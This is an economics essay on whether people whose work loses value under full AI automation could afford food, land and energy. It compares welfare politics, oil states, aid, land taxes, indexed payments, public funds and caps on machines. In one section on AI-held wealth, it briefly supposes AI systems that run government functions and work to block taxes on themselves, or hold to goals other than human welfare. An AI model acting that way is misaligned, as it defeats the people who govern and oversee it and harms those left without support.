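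But the assets might not keep their share, especially if their owners have to live on them. If new companies attract most of the growth and the median American's old investments fall to a tenth of their original share, her income would be back to about $8,600 despite the tenfold growth. That would cover less than half of what she needed if food and rent had doubled. Her prospects therefore depend on how soon she can buy into whatever AI makes valuable, and on what happens to the price of land.

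Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people with negligible capital might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, because they expect their governments to spend more on welfare as output grows. More than four in five people live outside rich democracies. In India, Brazil and South Africa, at least 95 per cent of people receive less than $100 a year from capital. Even a 25-fold increase would bring someone with $40 a year to $1,000, which is less than $3 a day.

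## Would governments and owners support people whose work has no value?

Someone with no wages and $40 a year from capital needs another $1,055 a year to reach $3 a day. An economy run by machines could easily produce enough for everyone in that position. Whether they would get it depends on governments and owners, who might no longer need anything from them.

### Nine trillion dollars

Giving all 8.2 billion people $3 a day would cost about $9 trillion a year, or about 5.5 per cent of world income. This share is based on an average world income of about €14,000 (roughly $20,000) per person, which, like the $3 line, is adjusted for the low cost of living in poor countries. The cost is 8.4 per cent of 2023 world GDP of $107 trillion, but that GDP figure is not adjusted in the same way.

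| Cost of staying alive | Share of world income now | Share in an economy ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| $3 a day | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| Twice as much | 11% | 1.1% |
| Ten times as much | 55% | 5.5% |

Even if demand from machines raised the price of necessities tenfold, the larger economy could keep everyone alive with the same share of its income as it would take today. If millions of people still went hungry, the cause would be how income was distributed rather than a lack of production.

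Three dollars a day wouldn't keep anyone alive in Ohio. The woman in the earlier example needs $9,000 a year. Giving that much to each of 340 million Americans would cost about $3.1 trillion, a tenth of American GDP. The federal government already spends roughly that much on Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid.

Helping only the poor currently costs far less than paying everyone. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 countries that are home to half of the world's poor. It estimates that targeted payments could cut extreme poverty there from 12 per cent of people to 1 per cent for $170 billion a year. That is 19 per cent of the cost of a universal basic income, which would pay everyone the same amount. The 2026 version puts the worldwide cost of targeted payments at $304 billion a year, an eighth of what the world spends on alcohol.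 But targeting saves money only because most people have wages. If wages vanished, about nine people in ten would need help, and the cost would be close to the full $9 trillion.

### Votes without work

Governments in rich countries typically spend about a fifth of GDP on pensions, health care and other social benefits. Pensioners are the most encouraging precedent. Most no longer work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their benefits because pensioners vote. After full automation, people without enough capital to live on would be a majority in most countries. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer) models an economy where the majority chooses the taxes. In the long run, the majority taxes capital more heavily than labour and uses the money to pay workers a partial basic income.

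Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Today, heavy taxes on high earners may discourage them from working or starting companies, but taxing a robot's owner doesn't reduce the robot's output. Voters also tend to see inequality from capital, especially inherited capital, as less fair than inequality from work. A tax on capital would still slow growth, but slightly slower growth would be tolerable in an economy that needs only half a per cent of its income to feed everyone.

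Democracies also have a good record of preventing famine. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze argued in 1989 that no democracy with a free press had suffered a major one. India had famines under British rule but has had none on that scale since independence, while China's famine of 1958–1961 killed tens of millions. When drought ruined harvests in the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government hired nearly five million people at the peak to build roads and dig wells. Hardly anyone else would have paid for their work at the time. The government paid because it could not afford to let them starve. (Critics cite deaths under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 as possible exceptions.)

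Drèze and Sen also found a limit to this protection. India's everyday death rate was higher than China's, and the difference added up to more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused. Newspapers and opposition parties punish a government for sudden mass starvation, but they can tolerate slow hunger for decades. If rents rose a few per cent a year and people's benefits didn't quite keep up, the harm would look more like slow hunger than sudden starvation.

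### What states needed people for

Governments may have become generous partly because they needed their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes, labour and soldiers. A country that wanted productive factories and a motivated army had good reason to open schools and extend the vote. If machines do the work and the fighting, a government loses much less by neglecting its people.

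Taxes would change first. Butterick notes in *Extinction-level capitalism* that income taxes supplied 48 per cent of American federal revenue in 2023 and payroll taxes 36 per cent. Most of this money comes from people's work, though some of the income tax falls on capital. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that as capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, the most that a government can raise from wages approaches zero as a share of output. Benefit claims would rise at the same time. The government would have to tax AI companies or their owners instead, which would give it more reason to keep them happy. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, therefore recommends that legislators act before they lose the incentive to do so.

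Governments also rely on soldiers and police officers, who have families among the people they police and sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this restraint by taking over surveillance and security. They also see a danger in the obvious remedy of having the state pay everyone's income, because people would then depend on the state completely just as they lose their influence over it.

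Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to destroy things. AI may let far more people build dangerous weapons, such as engineered viruses, and the threat of using them could give ordinary people enough power to demand a say. They want society to find a less catastrophic way of sharing power. The threat is also an unreliable basis for financial support, because a state that could detect every home-made virus could probably stop protests as well.

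The pensioner precedent also has weaknesses. Pensioners paid taxes for decades, many have children who work, and nearly everyone expects to grow old. The owners of AI would have no similar reason to expect to become poor. But the argument from usefulness explains why governments first granted rights better than it explains why they keep them. An elected politician needs votes, and a vote from someone with no job counts as much as any other. So the disagreement is largely about whether elections would still decide who governs.

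### What oil money did

Oil states are the closest available test, since a government with enough oil can fund itself without taxing anyone's work. Political scientists call these rentier states. The fear that AI revenue will also free governments from needing to tax work is called the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that seems to keep many oil and mineral exporters poor.

Oil-rich governments have a mixed record of supporting their people. *Position* says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Oman at least. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010.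 In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people there remain desperately poor while the president's circle keeps the oil money.

Oman's government began sharing its oil wealth with the population after a revolt. Oil was discovered in the 1960s, but Sultan Said refused to share the proceeds. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they "educated the people". His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent of spending to defence and 0.8 per cent to education. Left-wing rebels in the south then began to threaten the rest of the country, and in July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 to 68 by 1973. Qaboos had enough oil money to pay for both schools and soldiers, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

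Eibl and Hertog find a similar pattern worldwide. In oil-rich countries where a mass movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in those without such a threat. Separatist revolts had no clear benefit, probably because a ruler can't easily buy off people who want their own country. Revolts also didn't reliably improve welfare in countries without oil, whose rulers had less money to spend.

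Most earlier studies found that resource wealth makes health and education worse, but many of them compared oil states with equally rich countries that had no oil. Oil can raise a poor country's income long before the country has enough doctors, so it does badly in such a comparison. It is fairer to compare an oil state with how it would have fared without oil. According to Eibl and Hertog, the few studies that come closer to this comparison find that oil helps on average.

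The Gulf's hospitals offer limited reassurance about AI, because oil rulers shared their money when they feared losing power, and a ruler with automated police would have less to fear. Small payments also might not prevent unrest. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that sharing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict but sharing a small part can trigger it.

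Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and it shared the wealth without a revolt. The economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after oil discoveries, but that fairly democratic ones did not. This is good news for the United States and Europe, which would enter an AI boom with elections and courts in place. But Norway's government still needs Norwegian workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and no country has yet tried to remain a democracy without needing any of them.

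### People without a vote where the money is

Even the Gulf states reserve most of their generous welfare for citizens. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of Qatar's residents and receive little of its welfare. Most of humanity could be even more excluded than these foreigners, living in countries that have no AI industry to tax and unable to vote in the countries that do.

Governments of the poorest countries could not afford to support people whose work has no value. *Shortfall of domestic resources to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030* (2024) reports that countries with a GDP below about $2,000 per person can't end extreme poverty by themselves, even with a 50 per cent tax on all income above $10 a day. Much of that income comes from work, so full automation would reduce what these governments could tax.

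Foreign aid is shrinking. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that aid fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest drop on record, to $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of donors' income. Its *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts $152 billion for 2026 and a further fall by 2028. Food aid is set to be 44.5 per cent lower in 2026 than in 2024, and direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa is at its lowest since the early 2000s. The United States accounted for 70 per cent of the 2025 decline, so millions of people can lose support when one donor changes its policy.

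In an economy ten times larger, aid would not have to take a much larger share of income. Giving three dollars a day to each of the about 6.8 billion people outside rich democracies would cost $7.4 trillion a year at American prices, or perhaps $3 trillion if necessities in their countries cost 40 per cent as much. Donors with ten times today's income could pay the $3 trillion with about 0.45 per cent of that income. This is twice the share they give now but below the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent, which only a handful of countries meet.

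However, rich countries have not ended extreme poverty, although *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that they could almost do so today at a similar cost, 0.47 per cent of their GDP. This is the strongest evidence against assuming that people will get help because it is cheap. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution between countries would become more valuable after full automation, but consider it even more utopian than a global tax on capital. A country with low taxes could attract so much capital that it outgrew all the others, and they could then no longer put pressure on it.

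### Gifts from owners

Private owners could pay for everyone without agreeing among themselves. Suppose the richest 1 per cent of people received half of all income in the larger economy. Providing subsistence for everyone would take 1.1 per cent of their income, so one in ten of them could cover it by giving away 11 per cent of their own. Many religious people already give about that much.

Americans give around 2 per cent of GDP to charity each year, but only about 6 per cent of those gifts go to international causes. Much of the rest supports churches, universities and hospitals. Owners who give generously may still give little to strangers who are short of food.

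Giving also leaves an owner with less to give later. An owner who gives away 1 per cent of her wealth every year will, after a century, have 37 per cent of what she would have had if she had given nothing. Charitable foundations that spend slowly could avoid this, and Trammell and Patel expect them to receive a growing share of income. American foundations generally have to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, but one that earned 12.5 per cent could still double every decade. It might eventually be able to feed a continent, but many people would need food before then.

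### If AI systems hold most of the wealth

Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility of an AI system that effectively owns itself, which would have no shareholders to give anything away. Hanson argues that machines would respect people's property, which would protect savers but not help people without savings.

A tax could still be enough to keep people alive. In the valley from Korinek's model, where machines end up owning all the land, the rent comes to about $156,000 a day. Supporting 100 people at $25 each per day would take 1.6 per cent of it. The tax would have to fall on the land, because the machines' earnings from work cover only their upkeep.

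At first, politicians might find AI systems easier to tax than billionaires, since the systems could not vote and would have no human heirs to object. But Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments to rely on AI to draft laws, advise ministers and run the police. If those systems worked to prevent a tax, the government might not be able to collect it.

The outcome would then depend on what the makers had built the systems to do. Trammell and Patel suggest it may be much easier to bind an AI to a policy than to bind a person to one. An AI committed to feeding people could therefore be a more dependable donor than a billionaire, who can change his mind or leave everything to his children. But a commitment to some other goal could be just as firm, and an AI bound to it might not give up even 1.6 per cent of the rent.

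## Which rules would keep land, energy and food within reach?

A government that wants to keep everyone alive can still choose a rule that fails when prices change. A demanding test is whether people could still afford subsistence under the rule if land and other goods in fixed supply became a hundred times as expensive. That increase is smaller than the 500-fold rise in rents that Barnett's formula gave earlier.

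Suppose the woman who needs $9,000 a year has lost her job and owns nothing. Say $1,000 of the $9,000 ultimately pays for land, under her flat and in the fields that grow her food. The other $8,000 pays for buildings, power stations, lorries and other things that people or machines can make more of. If land becomes a hundred times as expensive, she needs $108,000 a year. Even if robots made everything else free, she would still need $100,000.

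### Cash that keeps up with rents

A fixed payment of $9,000 would then cover a twelfth of her costs. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) also warn that a basic income fixed in money would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy.

In a hypothetical district with 100 plots of land, ten tenants each receive $8,000 a year in public payments and spend half of it renting one plot. Farmers rent the other 90 plots at the same rent of $4,000. Then companies that run machines replace the farmers and bring $40 million a year to spend on land, which raises the rent to about $400,000 a plot. The tenants still pay landlords $40,000 between them, but that now rents a tenth of one plot instead of ten plots.

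If the government raises the payments until each tenant can keep a plot, the companies have to share the other 90 and the rent settles at about $444,000. Indexing therefore makes land 11 per cent more expensive than it would otherwise be. Critics of basic income often predict that landlords would absorb all of it. In Song's model, moving a small sum $\varepsilon$ from a taxpayer $h$ to a recipient $\ell$ changes the price of land by

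$$\frac{dp}{d\varepsilon} = \frac{\psi_\ell - \psi_h}{D}$$

where $\psi$ is the part of an extra dollar that each of them spends on land and $D$ is positive. Rents rise if the recipient spends more of it on land than the taxpayer would have, and stay the same if both spend equal parts. A tax on companies that would have spent the money on land could even lower rents.

The choice of index matters a great deal. Suppose land prices rise a hundredfold over ten years, other prices stay the same, and the average household spends 5 per cent of its budget on land.

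| How the payment is set | Payment in year ten | Share of her costs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in money | $9,000 | 8% |
| Indexed to average consumer prices | $53,550 | 50% |
| Indexed to her own costs a year earlier | $71,100 | 66% |
| Indexed to her own costs a month earlier | $104,200 | 97% |

An average price index doesn't track her costs because land takes up more of her budget than of other people's. Growiec and colleagues discuss indexing the payment to total output or total capital instead. That works if land's share of income is constant, since rents then rise in step with output. But in the earlier case where land was hard to replace, its share rose from 2 to 95 per cent, so rents rose nearly 48-fold relative to output. An index of food prices and rents is safer if officials update it often.

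Paying every American $108,000 a year would cost about $37 trillion, more than the country's current output. But most of that money would go on rent, which is somebody's income, so a government could tax it back.

### Food, homes and points

Governments can also give people necessities directly. Song compares handing out an automated good, such as meals from a robot kitchen, with giving cash. People are at least as well off with cash of equal value, because they can buy the meals or something they prefer. But if the aim is for everyone to have at least a set amount of the good, providing it directly costs least, because some people would spend the cash on other things. In a simulation of 500 people, direct provision raised the lowest amount anyone consumed from 2 units to 5, but reduced welfare as measured by people's own preferences.

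A ration of 2,000 calories a day needs no price index, which is a big advantage if politicians are slow to raise cash payments. But it doesn't make the food cheaper. When prices rise, a ministry that buys wheat on the market needs as much extra money as the recipient would. If the state owns the fields, it can keep supplying bread without finding that money, but it gives up the rent that a machine company would have paid.

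Song also considers public ownership of the fixed good, with people bidding for it in points that they can't sell. If person $i$ gets $B_i$ points, their amount of land is

$$s_i = \frac{B_i}{\sum_j B_j}\,\bar{S}$$

where $\bar S$ is all the land in the scheme. Money does not appear in the formula, so a machine company without points can't outbid anyone. This passes the hundredfold test, provided the scheme contains enough land.

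Economists object that equal points ignore differences in need. A family of six gets no more per person than a single adult, and someone who is happy in a small room can't sell the spare space to a neighbour who uses a wheelchair. In Song's model, points give the best total result only if each person's points are proportional to how much they value land. But if officials award more points for greater need, people have a reason to exaggerate their needs. Markets avoid these problems but give more land to people who are already rich. When Song simulates both, points do better than markets unless the people with the most money own clearly less of the land than others, which is rare in practice.

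### Land that people may not sell

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest legally barring people from transferring the land they already own, so that they could go on using it however expensive it became. They call the result a kind of human "reservation" in a world dominated by AI. Because energy is used up, they would give people permanent rights to a yearly amount. Alternatively, people could receive an income that officials regularly adjust to the prices of these resources.

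Korinek and Stiglitz expect people would otherwise sell their land, for two reasons. People may be less patient than machines, so they would accept money now for land their grandchildren will need. Machines may also earn more from the land and so offer more than any person would.

Someone who accepts the higher offer for a field, gets a fair price and lives on the returns may be better off than before. The danger is that they spend the money, invest it badly or sell before most of the rise in land prices. A family whose plot rents for $4,000 a year might sell it for $80,000. If the rent later reached $400,000 a year, the family would have given up its protection for a fifth of one year's rent.

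However, a ban on selling land can be very expensive. Suppose a plot is worth $4,000 a year to the family that lives on it and $400,000 a year to a machine company. If the family may neither sell nor lease it, the economy loses $396,000 a year and the family stays poor despite owning valuable land. If the law bans sales but allows leases of a year or two, the company can use the land, the family gets the rent, and its children still own the plot.

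Native American reservations offer some evidence of what owners lose when they can't freely sell their land. Between 1887 and 1934 the US government divided millions of acres of reservation land among households. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Property Rights, Land Use, and Economic Development* (2023) explains that officials could give full ownership to members they deemed "competent", who could then sell but also had to pay property tax. By 1934 about half of the allotments had become ordinary private land. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, by Dippel, Frye and Leonard, uses satellite images to compare neighbouring plots that owners can and can't sell. It links restrictions on selling to lower property values, less investment and higher transaction costs. Owners also find it harder to borrow against land that a lender couldn't sell. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Native American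 households are missing out on billions of dollars in land wealth.

Some of this cost probably comes from the way the government runs the system. When owners die, their heirs inherit shares of the same plot, so a plot may now have hundreds of owners who have to agree on its use. The history also supports Korinek and Stiglitz's concern. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, although much of the loss came from the government selling land it had declared surplus.

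A more serious limitation is that protected holdings do not help people who own no land. Giving everyone an equal amount of land would not always reduce inequality. In one of Song's simulations, equal division halves inequality in access to land if the richest people owned the most beforehand. If people with little money owned the most, as some small farmers do, equal division takes away their one advantage and inequality rises. A share of the rent from all land would be easier to give everyone than a plot, and it would leave the land available to whoever could use it best.

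### Taxing the rent

A land tax can provide that share. It doesn't reduce the supply of land, because people don't make more land when its price rises. Suppose a field in Illinois rents for $261 an acre and the state takes $200. The owner still earns more by renting out the field than by leaving it empty, and can't pass the tax on, because $261 was already the most that farmers would pay. Trammell and Patel add that landlords can't move their land abroad. If the tax were above $261, nobody would want to own the field.

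The revenue also grows with the problem. If $p$ is the rent on a unit of land, a tax at rate $\tau$ on all land raises $\tau p \bar S$. If people need a fraction $\sigma$ of the land to live, the rent on it is $\sigma p \bar S$. The price cancels out, so the tax can pay for their land at any price as long as

$$\tau \ge \sigma$$

In the district with 100 plots, the ten tenants need a tenth of the land, so a 10 per cent tax on land rent would cover their rent whether it was $4,000 or $444,000.

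If the state shares the revenue equally among $N$ people, someone who owns an amount $E$ of land receives, after paying their own tax,

$$\tau p\left(\frac{\bar S}{N} - E\right)$$

Anyone whose land is worth less than the average gains, and gains more as rents rise. A pensioner with a small house in an expensive city might lose, because even a small plot there can be worth more than the average. The state could let her postpone the tax until she sells or dies.

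Land taxes raise little today. Yearly property taxes, which cover buildings as well as land, bring in about 1 per cent of GDP in the average rich country and almost 3 per cent in the United States. Korinek and Lockwood note that taxes on fixed factors such as land can currently raise only limited revenue. Trammell and Patel say that natural resources earn about 5 per cent of income, which is too little to prevent extreme inequality even if the state took all of it.

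Guaranteeing subsistence is a less ambitious goal than limiting inequality. Land rent, at five per cent of American income, is about $4,550 per person, so a 100 per cent tax on it would pay half of the woman's $9,000 today. After a hundredfold rise in rents, the same tax would raise $455,000 per person, and a 24 per cent tax would be enough to pay her $108,000. But a land tax would raise too little if wages collapsed before land became expensive, perhaps because AI workers multiplied faster than factories. The state would then have to tax capital or consumption as well.

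Including city land would raise more. Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues find in *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus* that land makes up more than half of America's nonfinancial assets. Trammell and Patel agree that the share is much higher when urban land is included. But city land is valuable mainly because people want to be near one another, and some of that value could disappear if factories no longer need to be near workers.

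Foldvary (2015), in *There Will Always Be Labor*, expects far more. He argues that once machines make machines, a machine's price will fall to the cost of its materials and energy, so the gains will go to landowners. Sharing the rent equally would give each American about $50,000 a year. That equaled American income per person at the time, so he assumes nearly all income becomes rent. Growiec and colleagues expect robots and computing hardware to be the bottleneck instead, though their model omits land.

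Land taxes are also hard to administer, because the price of a farm includes its drains and irrigation, and taxing those would discourage farmers from building them. Korinek and Lockwood list radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and unique datasets as other resources that may be in fixed supply, but warn that some only look fixed. A heavy tax on mineral deposits might stop companies from searching for new ones. Growiec and colleagues expect an energy tax to be easier to administer than a robot tax, but it similarly discourages new power stations.

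A new land tax would also hit people who recently paid full price for a field. A government could avoid this by taxing only increases in rent from now on, an idea that John Stuart Mill supported in the nineteenth century. This tax would raise nothing at first, but if rents rose a hundredfold, 99 per cent of all rent would be taxable.

### Public funds and shares in AI

A government can also own assets and share the income. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which began by investing oil revenue, was worth $91.9 billion this year after a 12.42 per cent return, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Nearly 600,000 residents were each due a $1,000 dividend plus $200 towards energy costs, as *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports.

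The fund earned $8.2 billion, or about $13,700 per recipient. That is more than the woman needs to live on, although a fund that spent all its earnings would lose value to inflation. The dividend is much smaller partly because the legislature sets it and the fund also supplies about two thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that the state moved nothing into the protected part of the fund to offset inflation for a second year.

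Norway's fund is much bigger, at more than $300,000 per resident. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of it a year, or at least $9,000 per resident. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that Norway spends this money on public services instead of paying dividends. A Norwegian who lost all their income could still use public hospitals, but would need separate help to buy food.

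Whether a fund passes the hundredfold test depends on what it owns. Suppose a fund pays exactly the woman's $9,000 and gets 2 per cent of its income from land, roughly the share of Norway's fund held directly in property. A hundredfold rise in rents would triple its income, while her costs would rise twelvefold. To keep up, it would need a ninth of its income from land, the same share that land takes of her budget. Shares in AI companies could also keep the fund level with her costs, but only if their profits grew as fast as those costs.

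Universal basic capital would give each person assets. Growiec and colleagues like it because the payments would grow with the capital stock without needing to be indexed. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, or ownership would become concentrated again. This applies Korinek and Stiglitz's rule for land to shares. Trammell and Ho ask why the state shouldn't hand out cash instead and let people buy shares themselves. One answer is that many people would save too little, and another is that small investors can't buy into the best private companies.

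They also consider whether owners could defend their rights. In their most extreme proposal, each citizen could shut down a particular machine, much as workers can strike. They admit this might sound cartoonish and warn of immense risks if done badly, but the proposal addresses the worry that a government could stop paying people it no longer needs.

Someone has to pay for a public fund's assets. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by M. B. Garman that would make large companies transfer some of their shares to the fund, possibly based on their sales in the country so that they couldn't avoid it by moving abroad. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a similar equity tax on companies that make generative AI. The usual objection is that investors who have lost shares once will expect to lose more and will invest less. Setting the contribution in advance would ease that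 worry, but governments can break such promises.

Some AI developers have accepted the idea of higher taxes. Jackson and Kanik quote OpenAI, which in 2026 suggested raising taxes on corporate income and large capital gains, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that taxes would fall on "people like me". In Jackson and Kanik's model, the tax rate needed to keep displaced workers at their old level of consumption first rises and then falls as output grows. If the model included land, the rate might not fall, because the old level of consumption could keep getting more expensive.

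In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose taxing each use of an AI model. They argue that this would raise revenue where people use AI, even if the computers are abroad. Growiec and colleagues reply that software will become so plentiful that its share of income, and with it the revenue from the tax, will shrink towards zero. If so, the tax would raise little money by the time people most needed it.

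Korinek and Lockwood also calculate how heavily to tax an AI entity that owns all capital. A high tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. In their simplest version, the best yearly tax is $1 - \beta$ of the capital left after the entity's own spending, where $\beta$ is how much people value consumption next year compared with this year. If $\beta$ is 0.96, the tax is 4 per cent. The calculation doesn't include a minimum that people need to survive, so a government might have to take more at first.

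### Limits on what machines may use

A government could instead stop machines from bidding for certain things. If the law reserves good farmland for food, energy companies can't push up its rent. The law would have to exclude fuel crops as well, or food prices could jump as they did in 2007. A country would also need to deal with exports, because its farmers would otherwise sell food abroad whenever foreign buyers paid more.

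The cost depends on how good the solar developer's other sites are. By the earlier estimates, an acre of farmland is worth up to $875 a year to a developer whose next choice is a desert, and $6,000 if the next choice is American roofs. Subtracting the crop rent of $261 leaves a loss of about $600 to $5,700 an acre. At 0.47 acres of cropland per person, that is about $290 to $2,700 per person each year.

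Any rule that keeps the same land in food production has this drawback, including an indexed income. Economists tend to prefer the income because farmers would still face the high rent and look for ways to grow food on less land. Under zoning, farmland stays cheap, so nobody has much reason to use less of it. However, zoning doesn't depend on a payment arriving on time, which matters if rents can double in a year. Planners would still have to leave enough room for homes, or keeping food affordable would make housing expensive.

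Electricity rules can give households priority in a shortage. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires large new users such as data centres to be able to cut their demand when the grid is about to fail. Data centres lose some computing, usually for a few hours, so that homes can keep their heating on. The law does not help households that can't pay their bills the rest of the year.

The energy rights that Korinek and Stiglitz propose would help more. Suppose each household has a permanent right to 3 MWh a year at today's price of about $150 per MWh, and the market price rises to $15,000. The household still pays $450 a year. If it may sell what it doesn't use that year, it can earn almost $15,000 by saving 1 MWh, so it has a strong reason to insulate its home. A simple price cap would give it no such reason. Power companies or taxpayers bear the cost, because households get the electricity for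 far less than the market price.

The most drastic option is to limit the number of machines. In Plan A, a scenario that Larsen and colleagues published in 2026, countries cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits and share the proceeds as a citizens' dividend. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes a cap of fourfold growth a year and a permit price of about $200,000 per robot. Each million permits sold at that price would raise about $590 per American, so paying every American $9,000 a year would require selling about 15 million permits a year.

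The reviewer expects the robot cap to slow growth significantly and says it would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Growiec and colleagues see one advantage over a capital tax, since companies pay before they build and so have less chance to hide the machines. But at fourfold growth a year, machines would still multiply a hundredfold in a little over three years. Rodriguez and Cox describe the cap as one doubling a year, and at that rate the same increase would take less than seven years.

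A cap on growth delays the competition for land and energy without ending it. It also restricts machines that don't harm anyone's food supply. A limit on the farmland and river water that machines may use would still let a solar-powered factory in an empty desert expand.
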